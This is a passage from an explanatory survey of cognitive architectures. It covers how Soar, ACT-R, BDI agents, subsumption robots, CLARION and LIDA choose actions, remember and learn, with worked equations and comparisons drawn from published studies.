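The next time the agent is in this situation, the rule fires in the proposal phase, so there is no tie. The rule covers a single choice, whereas an ICARUS skill stores a series of steps. The tutorial describes this as an advantage because a rule learned on one problem may help with part of another.

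*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* describes a recent redesign of chunking that ensures each new rule is correct relative to the substate reasoning it summarises, but that reasoning can itself be wrong. If the agent had a mistaken idea of what pouring does, it would learn a mistaken rule and skip the look-ahead in which it might have noticed the error. Chunking also requires the same reasoning to always give the same result, so Soar does not use it when the decisions in a substate depended on numeric preferences, which express expected reward.

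Ties are only one of several types of impasse:

| Impasse | Cause | What can resolve it | Rules the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No operator is available | Proposing one | Proposal rules |
| Tie | The preferences do not separate the candidates | Preferring one, or making them indifferent | Evaluation rules |
| Conflict | A is better than B, and B is better than A | Requiring one, or rejecting the other | Evaluation rules |
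| Operator no-change | The agent has selected an operator but cannot finish applying it | Carrying it out through smaller operators | Application rules |
| Constraint failure | Two operators are required, or one is both required and prohibited | Withdrawing one of the clashing preferences | |

The operator no-change impasse lets a Soar agent carry out complex activities. A household robot may select "fetch" without having any rule that performs it in one step. In the substate, other rules propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning, and some of these lead to substates of their own. The resulting hierarchy resembles ICARUS's skills and subskills, but it arises from whichever operators the rules propose at the time, not from a stored structure.

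An agent in a substate still responds to changes in its surroundings. In an example from the manual, an agent is deciding which of two blocks to move when a child throws one of them out of the window. The impasse disappears because there is no longer anything to decide, and the agent learns nothing from it. A harder case is a robot that has decided in a substate to travel a long way, partly because it has plenty of power. If the power then failed, an agent in Soar 7 might have kept to its decision unless the programmer had foreseen the problem. Soar now tracks the facts on which such decisions depend and discards the substate when any of them changes.

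### Soar's other kinds of learning and memory

Later versions of Soar include reinforcement learning. Some evaluation rules create numeric preferences, each giving the reward the agent expects from an operator in a certain kind of situation. After the agent applies the operator, Soar adjusts the number toward the reward received plus the reward expected from the next operator selected. The numbers affect a choice only if the other preferences do not settle it. A programmer can therefore forbid a robot to take any action that would cause a collision, and let it learn by trial and error which of the remaining actions is fastest.

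Soar also gained two long-term memories besides its rules. *Semantic memory* contains facts, such as a map of a building or the meaning of a word. *Episodic memory* contains a snapshot of the agent's top-level state from the end of every decision, so a robot can recall where it last saw someone and replay what happened next. To search either memory, a rule places a partial description in working memory, and the memory returns the best match. Keeping all this knowledge in working memory would make matching the rules much slower. Soar stores episodes automatically, but the agent has to store facts deliberately.

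### ACT-R's modules and buffers

ACT-R consists of *modules* that each deal with one kind of information, such as vision, hand movements, facts or current goals. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues associate these modules with distinct regions of the brain. Each module connects to the production rules through one or more *buffers*, and an ordinary buffer holds only one item at a time. Together, the buffers make up ACT-R's working memory. The rules can test only what is in the buffers, so a fact in long-term memory has no effect on the rules until it reaches a buffer.

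An item in a buffer is a small record with labelled slots, such as one for a person's name and one for a room number. This record is called a *chunk* in ACT-R, but in Soar a chunk is a learned rule.

Suppose someone asks a model of a new employee which room a colleague works in. One rule matches the question and requests the relevant fact. The memory module searches for it and places it in the retrieval buffer. Another rule then matches the fact and sends an answer to the speech module. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds, according to *Introduction to ACT R*, and only one can fire at a time. The modules work in parallel, so the agent can keep looking around during the memory search. But two tasks have to take turns if both need a rule, or both need to recall something, at the same moment.

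### How quickly a fact comes to mind

Whether the employee remembers the room, and how soon, depends on the fact's activation. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives this equation for base-level activation:

```
B = ln( t1^(-d) + t2^(-d) + ... + tn^(-d) )
```

*B* is the fact's base-level activation, *n* is the number of times the agent has used the fact, and *t1* to *tn* are the seconds since each use. The decay rate *d* is usually 0.5, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. Each use raises the activation, but this effect shrinks with time, so facts that the agent has used often and recently have the highest activation.

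The total activation also depends on what the agent is currently doing:

```
A = B + W1*S1 + W2*S2 + ... + Wm*Sm + noise
```

*A* is the total activation, and *m* is the number of items in the agent's current goal. *W1* to *Wm* are their weights, which are equal shares of a fixed amount of attention, *W*. *S1* to *Sm* are the strengths of association between each item and the fact. Each strength is approximately the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the agent needs the fact when that item is present to the probability that it needs the fact in general. *Noise* is a random amount that a modeller may leave out.

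Activation then determines the retrieval time:

```
T = F * e^(-f*A)
```

*T* is the retrieval time in seconds, *e* is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), *F* is the latency factor, and *f* is the latency exponent. Both *F* and *f* default to 1 in *Run ACT-R Simulation*, a web page for running models.

Suppose the employee used the colleague's room number 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. With *d* at 0.5, these uses contribute 0.316 and 0.1, which sum to 0.416 and give a base-level activation of about -0.88. If nothing else adds activation and *F* is 1 second, retrieval takes about 2.4 seconds. Including the time for the two rules, the employee needs about 2.5 seconds to begin an answer. Another use 1 second ago would add 1 to the sum, raising the activation to about 0.35 and cutting the retrieval time to about 0.7 seconds.

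Context can have a similar effect. Suppose the fact has only its original two uses, the goal contains two items, and *W* is 1, so each item has a weight of 0.5. One item is the colleague's name, which makes the fact four times as likely to be needed, and the other is unrelated to the fact. The name adds half the logarithm of 4, or about 0.69, to the fact's activation, which halves the retrieval time to 1.2 seconds.

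ACT-R also has a *retrieval threshold*, the lowest activation at which the agent can recall a fact. The web page sets this to 0 by default, so the 2.4-second retrieval would not happen. The employee would not remember the room until the third use, and without noise or further use would forget it again about 2.7 seconds later. A modeller would have to choose a lower threshold to produce a more plausible employee. Freedom to adjust such settings makes it easier to fit one set of results, so a good fit is stronger evidence for the model when the modeller has kept the settings from an earlier task.

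The shape of forgetting is harder to adjust. For a fact the agent has used only once, the equations imply that retrieval time grows as a power of the delay since that use. With *d* at 0.5, retrieval time doubles when the delay is four times as long. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999) cite earlier work by Schooler and Anderson showing that a power function also describes how people's response times change with delay.

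*Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, objects that no single text defines the whole theory and that important parts, such as the decay rate, vary between sources without explanation. It also says that ACT-R publications describe some quantities as the log odds of an event without proving this. If so, the equations may still predict memory well, but the argument that they follow from the probability of needing a fact is incomplete.

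### How ACT-R chooses and learns rules

When several rules match, ACT-R compares their utilities. The highest usually wins, though noise sometimes lets another rule through. *Introduction to ACT R* gives the current equation for learning utilities, which applies to recent rules whenever the agent receives a reward:

```
new U = U + a * (R - t - U)
```

*U* is the rule's present utility, *a* is the learning rate, *R* is the reward, and *t* is the time between the rule's firing and the reward. A rule with a utility of 5 that immediately earns a reward of 10, at a learning rate of 0.2, rises to 6. The same reward again would raise it to 6.8, and further rewards would bring it closer to 10. If the first reward came two seconds after the rule fired, the utility would rise only to 5.6. Rules that fired long before the reward gain less, but a useless rule that fired just before the reward gains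 as much as a useful one. The agent can correct this only over many attempts, because the useless rule also fires before failures.

An older version of ACT-R calculated utility as the chance of success multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the average time taken. *Introduction to ACT R* says there is no strong theory or evidence for any particular system of reinforcement learning here, so this equation is one of the less secure parts of ACT-R.

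ACT-R creates new rules through *production compilation*, which merges two rules that have fired one after the other. If the employee model keeps answering the same question about a colleague, it can merge the rule for requesting the room number with the rule for saying it. The new rule contains that colleague's room number, so it needs no retrieval and takes only 50 milliseconds. It starts with a low utility, so the model keeps using the original pair at first. Each time the model creates the same rule again, the rule's utility increases, until the model eventually chooses it over the original pair.

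### The two designs side by side

Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds that the architectures have much the same structure. Each has separate parts for perception, working memory, procedural memory, long-term memory for facts, and motor control, connected in the same way. He had already used this overlap as a starting point for the Common Model of Cognition. In both architectures, behaviour comes from a long series of small choices, without separate modules for planning or language. Both learn which choices lead to reward and compile reasoning into new rules. Soar's semantic memory also uses the kind of activation that ACT-R introduced.

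Laird also points out that in both Soar and ACT-R, the agent cannot read the numbers that guide retrieval and choice. An ACT-R agent, for example, cannot check a fact's activation to judge how confident to be in it, though it can detect that the fact was slow to arrive. It can also raise the activation by rehearsing the fact. Laird suggests that an architecture might let the agent read these numbers without letting it change them.

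| | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Any number of linked items | A fixed set of buffers |
| What the agent selects | An operator, supported by several rules | A single rule |
| Basis for the choice | Preferences, with expected reward if they leave it open | Degree of match and utility |
| Response to missing knowledge | An impasse and a substate | Whatever the programmer's rules provide for |
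| Long-term memory besides rules | Separate stores for facts and episodes | One store |
| Source of a new rule | The reasoning in a substate | Two rules that fired in sequence |
| When a new rule takes effect | Immediately | After the agent has learned it repeatedly |

Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference. An agent working through a long sum has to keep track of partial results. In Soar, it can leave them all in working memory, where its rules can match them at any time. In ACT-R, it soon runs out of buffers, so it has to store some in long-term memory and retrieve them later. Each retrieval takes time and may fail.

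This makes the architecture slower and less reliable for engineers but, like the removal of ACT-R's goal stack, brings it closer to human forgetting. *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) describes the software as a way to explain how people perform one task and predict how they will perform others. Soar's developers, by contrast, say on the project's website that Soar should have all the basic capabilities behind human thought and perform them efficiently. Programmers who use ACT-R for practical work often add task-specific buffers, which relaxes the limits that make it a theory of how people think.

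The aims also help explain what happens when an agent doesn't know what to do. Soar records the failure and its type in working memory, and creates a substate in which the agent can reason about it. In ACT-R, a buffer shows when an attempt to recall a fact has failed, and a rule can respond to that, but no buffer shows a failure to find a suitable rule. If two rules match equally well, ACT-R chooses between them using utility and noise, without further reasoning. A modeller who thinks that people would stop and compare the options has to write rules that do so. A general-purpose agent will often meet situations its programmers did not foresee, so it benefits more from a built-in response.

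Soar's approach to learning suits an agent that should not have to solve the same problem twice. People usually need practice before a new procedure becomes automatic, and ACT-R reflects this by changing utility gradually. According to Laird, researchers who modelled human skill learning closely in Soar had to modify it so that an agent must learn a rule several times before using it.

Laird co-created Soar, and his paper compares designs rather than testing both programs on the same tasks. He says that planning is harder to achieve in ACT-R. He says the same of reasoning about one's own reasoning, but adds that researchers have explored this relatively little in ACT-R. He imagines a possible architecture that combines Soar's operators with ACT-R's small working memory, perhaps with an extra buffer to describe an impasse. He leaves open whether such an agent could still do the complex reasoning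 that Soar's substates allow, and whether its limits would match people's.

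## How do the belief-desire-intention, subsumption, CLARION and LIDA architectures work?

Soar and ACT-R build behaviour out of production rules, while the four architectures in this section each start from a different idea. A belief-desire-intention agent acts on plans it has committed to. A subsumption robot responds to its sensors through layers of simple circuits. CLARION combines explicit rules with tendencies that a neural network has learned. LIDA acts on whatever wins a competition for its attention.

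### Belief-desire-intention: committing to a plan

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture grew out of the philosophy of action. Many philosophers had held that an intention is only a combination of desires and beliefs. On this view, a man's intention to catch the 8:15 train consists of his desire to get to work and his belief that the train will take him there. Bratman (1984) argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions are a separate state of mind, because people use them to settle in advance what they will do.

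Bratman points out that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both, but intending to do both would be a mistake. Intentions are parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate their actions over time and with other people's. A plan that no one could carry out is useless for this purpose, so a person's intentions, unlike her desires, have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. An intention can also settle a choice between two options that her desires and beliefs make equally attractive.

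Because intentions must be consistent, Bratman separates what people intend from what they do intentionally. Suppose a player aims at two video-game targets, one with each hand. He knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. Yet he cannot rationally have intended to hit it, because he would then have intended to hit the second one too, and he knew he could not hit both. Bratman concludes that someone who does a thing intentionally must intend something, but not always that thing.

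Philosophers still dispute his account. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) defends the older view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. The engineering case for BDI holds whichever view is right, because it rests on the fact that thinking takes time.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) made that case in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. While an agent deliberates, the world may change enough to invalidate its conclusions. Plans reduce deliberation in two ways. First, a plan gives the agent a definite problem to work on. Once a woman has decided to buy a certain book, for example, she has to work out how to get to the shop and how to pay. Second, a plan rules out options that conflict with it. If she plans to pay in cash, she need not consider a lunch that would use up all her cash. Plans can start out incomplete, since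 working out details far ahead is often not worth the trouble, but the agent has to fill them in by the time it needs them.

In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, a filter checks whether each new option is compatible with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about the options that pass and normally ignores the rest. A *filter override* is a set of conditions under which the agent weighs an incompatible option against its present plan instead of ignoring it.

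The paper's example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display but finds something unexpected on arrival. The paper calls the robot *cautious* if it reconsiders its plan and *bold* if it does not.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
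| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the small gain is worth less than the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because the plan stays the same |
| A spare tube, inferior to the one Rosie brought | Keeps to the plan | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Keeps to the plan | No, because a quick comparison would have paid off |
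| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Keeps to the plan | Yes, because the comparison would have displaced important work |

No setting of the override gets every case right, because a robot that wastes less time on pointless comparisons will also miss more worthwhile improvements. The best setting depends on the job. Other researchers later tested bold and cautious agents in simulations.

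Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned these ideas into a general program. On each cycle, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the list of recent events and generates options.
2. It deliberates and selects some of the options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If one of its intentions calls for an action now, it carries out the action.
5. It adds any new outside events to the list.
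6. It drops the desires and intentions it has fulfilled, and those it can no longer fulfil.

The pure form of this program is impractical because it requires the agent to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff therefore describe a simpler version based on the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first working BDI programs. The agent stores only plain facts about the present, along with a library of ready-made plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold before it can start, and a list of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of plans, with the plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that called for it. The agent can have several stacks at once and suspend one while it works on another.

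They applied the approach to air traffic in OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind and ordering the landings, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. The agent that ordered the landings kept to its schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its time, the agent left the schedule alone. An agent following classical decision theory would have recalculated the whole sequence, while an ordinary computer program would have followed the original sequence to the end.

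Rao and Georgeff call this *single-minded* commitment. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intentions, and an *open-minded* one may also drop an intention because its desires have changed. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice among the three to the designer.

Decision theorists had objected that beliefs and desires were enough without intentions, while some sociologists and researchers on groups of agents had objected that three attitudes were too few. Rao and Georgeff answered the decision theorists with the argument from changing conditions. They told the others that they claimed only that the three attitudes were necessary, not sufficient.

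A more lasting complaint is that the basic BDI design has no mechanism for learning and no special provision for dealing with other agents. In a panel debate published as *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, replied that his theory concerns how intentions focus reasoning. It has to be compatible with learning and social behaviour, but it doesn't have to explain them, and she saw nothing in it that would make an agent bad at either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a BDI agent still depends on the plans its programmers have written. Those plans are at least easy to change. Rao and Georgeff report that in one air-combat simulation, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time to revise the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

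Milind Tambe, who spoke for the Soar community on the panel, thought Soar might provide the missing mechanism. He matched a BDI agent's intentions to the operators a Soar agent has selected, its desires to Soar's goals, and its commitment strategy to the conditions for ending an operator. He suggested that because the two architectures match so closely, BDI researchers could learn from Soar's experience with chunking.

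### Subsumption: layers without a central model

In the mid-1980s, most researchers built mobile robots that sensed their surroundings, updated a model of the world, made a plan from the model and then executed it. The world often changed while the robot was planning, and a single unexpected outcome could leave it carrying out the rest of its plan in the wrong place. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot took a wrong turn and someone had to chase it to hit the emergency stop.

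Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that an engineer had to build every link of this chain before the robot could do anything at all. He divided the work by behaviour instead, into eight levels of competence:

- **Level 0:** avoid contact with objects.
- **Level 1:** wander without hitting anything.
- **Level 2:** explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
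- **Level 3:** build a map and plan routes.
- **Level 4:** notice changes in the surroundings.
- **Level 5:** reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them.
- **Level 6:** make and carry out plans that change the world.
- **Level 7:** reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit.

The engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it and never alters it again. The next layer can read the signals inside the first and replace some of them with its own. Brooks calls the result a *subsumption architecture* because each new layer can take over, or subsume, the role of the layers below. If a higher layer doesn't produce output in time, the lower ones keep working.

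Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages along fixed wires. A module can be in only a few states, though it can also store some data. The modules have no shared memory, and no central module controls them. They don't acknowledge messages, and Brooks says messages get lost quite often.

Suppose that a robot is wandering about an office and there is a chair ahead of it, slightly to the right:

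1. The sonar measures the distance to the objects around the robot.
2. One module treats each sonar reading as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so a chair half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away.
3. The wandering layer supplies a heading, which acts as a pull.
4. The "avoid" module adds the pushes and the pull to get a direction, which in this case lies to the left of the original heading.
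5. If the combined force is strong enough, the module sends a command to turn that way.

The robot steers around the chair without identifying it as a chair or placing it on a map. Skipping these steps made subsumption robots fast. Gat writes that they were already moving quickly around the laboratory while rival robots were still planning.

It is less clear whether such a system can also plan. Brooks's list includes planning at levels 3, 6 and 7, and Gat notes that the 1986 paper presents the layers as compatible with conventional methods. Brooks later rejected plans and symbolic representations altogether. The wiring rules allow a planner, because a module can store data, which could include a map. But without a shared memory, the other modules would have only the information about the map that this module sent them.

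In practice, subsumption robots achieved only the lower items on the list. Gat considers Herbert, a robot that looked for empty drink cans in an office and brought them back, the high point of the approach. There was no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a fault, and by 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched it.

Gat attributes this limit partly to a problem that the robotics researchers Hartley and Pipitone described in 1991. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers separately. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, may force them to redesign the whole controller. Hartley and Pipitone also found that a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher layer.

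Brooks responded by reducing the wiring and letting behaviours communicate through the world, with each one reacting to changes another had made. Hartley and Pipitone found that this seldom helped, because situations that look alike can call for different actions. A corridor looks the same to a robot whether or not it has searched the room at the far end, so the robot has to remember. Memory also helps when the sensors fail. Sonar can miss a wall because of the way sound reflects off it, but a robot that remembers detecting the wall a moment ago is less likely to drive into it.

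Several groups reached a compromise at about the same time. They kept fast reactions in the bottom layer, put a slow planner in the top layer, and added a middle layer to choose which reaction to run at each moment. Jonathan Connell, who had built Herbert, used subsumption for the middle layer. Gat designed one of these three-layer systems, so he is not a neutral judge of the designs they replaced. Still, Connell's version suggests that subsumption and planning can work in the same robot if a separate layer does the planning.

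### CLARION: rules and habits together

People can often do things they can't explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright. They can also turn explicit instructions into habits, as learner drivers do. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist, designed CLARION to account for both. In ACT-R, practice mainly turns knowledge that the agent has to look up into rules that it applies directly, whereas in CLARION an agent can also start with a skill and derive rules from it.

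CLARION has two levels. The *explicit* level contains rules that a person could state in words. The *implicit* level is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many numerical connections. Its knowledge is a set of tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, and no single connection corresponds to a rule. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, credit the design with combining flexible deliberation and the low effort of practised behaviour.

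One of the tasks Sun's group used was steering a simulated underwater vessel through a minefield with the help of sonar. A single step goes roughly like this:

1. The network rates each possible action in the present situation.
2. The agent finds the explicit rules that match, and these recommend actions too.
3. The agent combines the two levels, for instance by adding their ratings with a weight for each. Alternatively, it can pick one level at random and follow that.
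4. It acts, and receives a reward or a penalty.
5. The network adjusts its rating of that action by reinforcement learning, much as Soar adjusts its numeric preferences.
6. The agent revises its explicit rules in the light of the result.

The explicit level can change the choice. In this example, with invented ratings, the network has a weight of 0.7 and the rules have a weight of 0.3:

| Action | Network's rating | Rules' rating | Combined |
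|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Turn right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Go straight on | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The network slightly favours turning left, but a rule recommends turning right, and right wins.

The rule may have come from the network. Suppose that on an earlier run the vessel was moving slowly, with a mine close on the left and open water on the right, and the network alone steered it to the right. The turn succeeded, so the agent created a rule with all three conditions. If the rule keeps working, the agent tries a more general version without the condition about speed. If that version fails when the vessel is moving fast, the agent narrows the rule again. The agent can thus gain explicit knowledge that no programmer or teacher supplied.

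Knowledge can also pass from the rules to the network. An agent given instructions at first follows them through its explicit level. The network learns from every action the agent takes, whichever level proposed it, so it gradually acquires the same behaviour and can produce it without the rules.

Learning of this kind requires a standard of success, which comes from CLARION's *motivational subsystem*. This contains bodily drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of danger, and social ones, such as belonging and fairness. The strength of a drive depends on the agent's need and on what the surroundings offer, so a hungry agent has a stronger drive to eat when food is nearby. The *metacognitive subsystem* uses the drives to select a goal and to decide which results to reward, which influences what the agent learns.

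The division into two levels is CLARION's most distinctive feature and the easiest to challenge. Some psychologists doubt that people have a separate implicit way of learning, and suspect that volunteers who seem unable to explain a skill know more than the experimenter's questions reveal. Sun replies that hardly any task is purely implicit or purely explicit, and that researchers need to explain how the two interact. His view fits everyday experience but makes the theory harder to test, because a modeller who can adjust the weight of each level can fit a wide range of results. ACT-R's adjustable settings raise the same difficulty.

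### LIDA: a competition for attention

LIDA is based on *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the nervous system consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without awareness. Groups of these processes, called coalitions, compete for attention. The winning coalition's content enters a *global workspace*, from which it is broadcast to all the other processes. The broadcast brings in any processes that can help deal with the situation. According to Baars, the content of the broadcast is what a person is conscious of at that moment.

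The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group built LIDA as a computational version of the theory. It extends an earlier program, IDA, which found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Wallach, Franklin and Allen's *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* sets out the whole cycle as a basis for modelling moral choices. LIDA addresses the problem that an agent in complicated surroundings has too much in front of it to consider at once.

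Imagine a LIDA agent that is crossing a road on its way to lunch when a truck comes round the corner:

1. Sensory memory detects simple features, and perceptual memory recognises a truck coming closer. It also activates a feeling of fear.
2. These enter a workspace, where they call up related memories, such as a near miss on the same road.
3. *Codelets*, small programs that each do one job, assemble a model of the situation. One of them might connect the truck's path with the agent's own.
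4. Other codelets pick out parts of this model and form coalitions. One coalition contains the truck, its path and the fear, and another contains the café across the road and the agent's hunger.
5. The coalitions compete, and the one with the truck wins.
6. The architecture broadcasts the winning content. In procedural memory it matches stored templates for action, such as stepping back and running.
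7. An action selection mechanism chooses one of these, say stepping back, and the agent does it.

The workspace in the second step holds the agent's entire model of the situation, unlike the global workspace, which holds only the part that wins the competition. LIDA therefore still has to interpret the whole scene on every cycle, as ICARUS does when it draws all the conclusions its concepts allow. The competition reduces how much the agent has to consider when it chooses an action.

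Wallach and colleagues estimate that a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in humans. Cycles overlap, so five to ten can begin every second, but only one broadcast can happen at a time. Harder decisions take many cycles. The developers cite neuroscience findings consistent with this timing but acknowledge that none is conclusive.

Learning happens at the broadcast, so the agent learns only from what it has attended to. After the incident above, it might remember the truck but not the café. The broadcast can strengthen the agent's ability to recognise something or add new things it can recognise. It can also store the event, first in a temporary memory and later, if the record hasn't faded, in a long-term one. Each action template has a number for how likely the action is to produce its expected result in a given context, and experience changes that number. LIDA creates new memories freely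 on every cycle and lets them decay unless later cycles reinforce them.

Feelings motivate a LIDA agent as drives motivate a CLARION agent, but LIDA has no separate subsystem for them. Each feeling, such as fear of a truck or relief at reaching the pavement, is an item in perceptual memory with a positive or negative value and an activation that represents its current strength. Feelings enter the workspace along with everything else the agent perceives, so they can influence what it attends to and what it does.

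The main weakness of LIDA is that much of it had been designed but not programmed when Wallach and colleagues described it. They had not yet designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to, which matters a great deal in an architecture based on attention. The developers still call LIDA a computational model because they have designed all of its modules and most of its processes with a program in mind. They add that no single implementation could suit every agent, because each agent needs sensors, actions and motivations suited to its surroundings.

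The second point is true of any architecture, including Soar. It explains why there is no single LIDA program, but it doesn't show whether the complete cycle would work. For example, the competition between coalitions may be easy to describe for a truck and a café but much harder to get right when hundreds of codelets are active. IDA's success with sailors' postings is evidence that the general approach can produce a useful agent, though IDA worked in one narrow field and had fewer forms of learning than LIDA. A failure of LIDA would not refute Baars's theory, since separate teams led by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan have modelled parts of it in other ways.

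## What have side-by-side comparisons of architectures found?

Researchers have compared cognitive architectures by listing their functions side by side, by counting features across dozens of projects, by imagining a very demanding task, and by connecting two of them to a real robot. The leading designs have much of their overall structure in common. Many also share the same gaps, especially in perception and in learning new skills without a programmer's help. These comparisons don't show which architecture performs best, because none of them tested all its systems on the same tasks.

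### Six designs, function by function

In *Integrated cognitive architectures*, Chong, Tan and Ng (2009) compared Soar, ACT-R, ICARUS, BDI, subsumption and CLARION. They examined how each design handles the functions an agent needs, such as perception, memory, goals, planning and learning, as well as how it relates to neurobiology and what people had used it for. They concluded that none of the six provided a full solution at the level of human intelligence, but that useful design principles had emerged.

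A grid shows the appeal of this method. The one below uses some of the same headings, with entries drawn from published descriptions of each design:

| | Long-term knowledge | Goals | Without a ready answer | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Rules, facts and episodes | States to reach, with substates for unsettled choices | Reasons in a substate | New rules from substates; rewards; stored facts and episodes |
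| ACT-R | Rules and facts | An item in a buffer | Depends on the programmer's rules | Activation, utility and merged rules |
| ICARUS | Concepts and skills | Instances of concepts | Means-ends analysis | New skills from solved problems |
| BDI | A library of plans | Desires, and intentions the agent keeps | Depends on the plan library | None in the basic design |
| Subsumption | The wiring of the layers | Implicit in the wiring | Lower layers keep working | None in the original design |
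| CLARION | Explicit rules and a neural network | A subsystem picks them, guided by drives | Follows the network's tendencies | Rewards; rules derived from the network |

The grid shows an engineer whose robot has to learn while it works that BDI and subsumption would need additions. But it doesn't distinguish deliberate omissions from other gaps. Brooks left out a central memory on purpose, and this made his robots faster. The grid also doesn't show how well each feature works. ICARUS and CLARION both have an entry under learning, but ICARUS can learn to clear a tower of any height from one tower of three blocks, while CLARION's network changes a little after each action.

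Langley and colleagues made a smaller comparison, describing ACT-R, Soar, ICARUS and Prodigy in order of how much each project emphasised explaining human behaviour. Prodigy, which researchers developed from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, combines ideas that the other projects kept separate. It solves problems by means-ends analysis, as ICARUS does, but its rules select, reject or prefer options, much as Soar's preferences do. Where a Soar agent would reach an impasse, Prodigy chooses at random and backtracks if the choice fails. It also keeps statistics on the rules it learns and discards those that don't make problem solving more efficient.

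All four architectures do some of their work in parallel, especially memory search, but make decisions in only one or a few modules. Langley and colleagues left out pure neural networks because, as far as they knew, none had yet shown the breadth expected of a cognitive architecture.

### Eighty-four architectures on one map

Most surveys cover the same dozen or so well-known architectures. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that about three hundred exist and found 195 of them in 17 sources, including earlier surveys and online catalogues. ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, ICARUS, EPIC and LIDA appear in most of these sources, while nearly all the others get only a brief entry in a catalogue.

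They narrowed the list to 84. To qualify, an architecture needed a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application beyond a simple demonstration. It also needed mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, though they relaxed some conditions for recent projects. They excluded large-scale brain simulations and the deep learning work then under way at Google and Facebook, which they thought was not yet a unified model. Forty-nine of the 84 were still active. Because the selection favours projects that were published and used, it reveals less about ideas that researchers tried and dropped.

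| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Vision, though more than half the architectures simulate it | Smell (three architectures) and taste (one) |
| Visual attention | Choosing what to look at | Suppressing what is irrelevant |
| Choosing actions | Planning combined with choices made on the spot | Classical planning alone, or reactions alone |
| Memory | Working memory (all), and facts or procedures (almost all) | Ways to maintain a very large memory |
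| Learning | Learning from reward (nearly half) | Becoming more sensitive to a repeated stimulus |

Agents with simulated vision usually skip the difficult task of identifying objects from images, because the simulator supplies each object's identity, location and colour, as in ICARUS's city and Blocks World. Most systems that worked from real images could recognise only a handful of kinds of object. Leabra, an architecture modelled on the brain, was the only one that could distinguish dozens.

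The architectures were also weak at combining senses. Nearly half had more than two kinds of sensory input, but most used only two at a time. In humans, seeing a speaker's lips can change which sound the listener hears. Kotseruba and Tsotsos knew of no work on such effects in any cognitive architecture.

They found little work on large memories either, because most agents have narrow tasks and run only for a short time. An early estimate put human long-term memory at around 100,000 concepts. Researchers had reached that scale in a few projects, for instance by connecting Soar and ACT-R to an ordinary database. Simpler methods would probably be too slow, even on faster computers.

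Nineteen of the 84 architectures did not learn at all, even though learning was required. Some were too new to have this ability. Others, such as EPIC, are built to reproduce how people perform a task they already know, which does not require learning.

### What the leading designs agree on

John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom compared Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture by Rosenbloom, and proposed what the three agree on as a standard model of the mind. Researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. It describes an agent with separate short-term and long-term memories, a few general-purpose modules, and behaviour that builds up over many brief cycles. They wanted to give researchers in different fields a shared reference point, so that someone with a new architecture could explain where it differs from the others and why.

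Choi did this for ICARUS in 2017, going through the model claim by claim:

| Claim in the model | ICARUS |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory contains symbols, with added data about them | Yes, and the data can include how recent an item is |
| Facts have their own long-term memory | Not in most versions, though some beliefs can stay fixed |
| A few modules serve every subject | Yes, for inference, execution, problem solving and learning skills |
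| A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds | Yes for execution and problem solving, but inference is faster |
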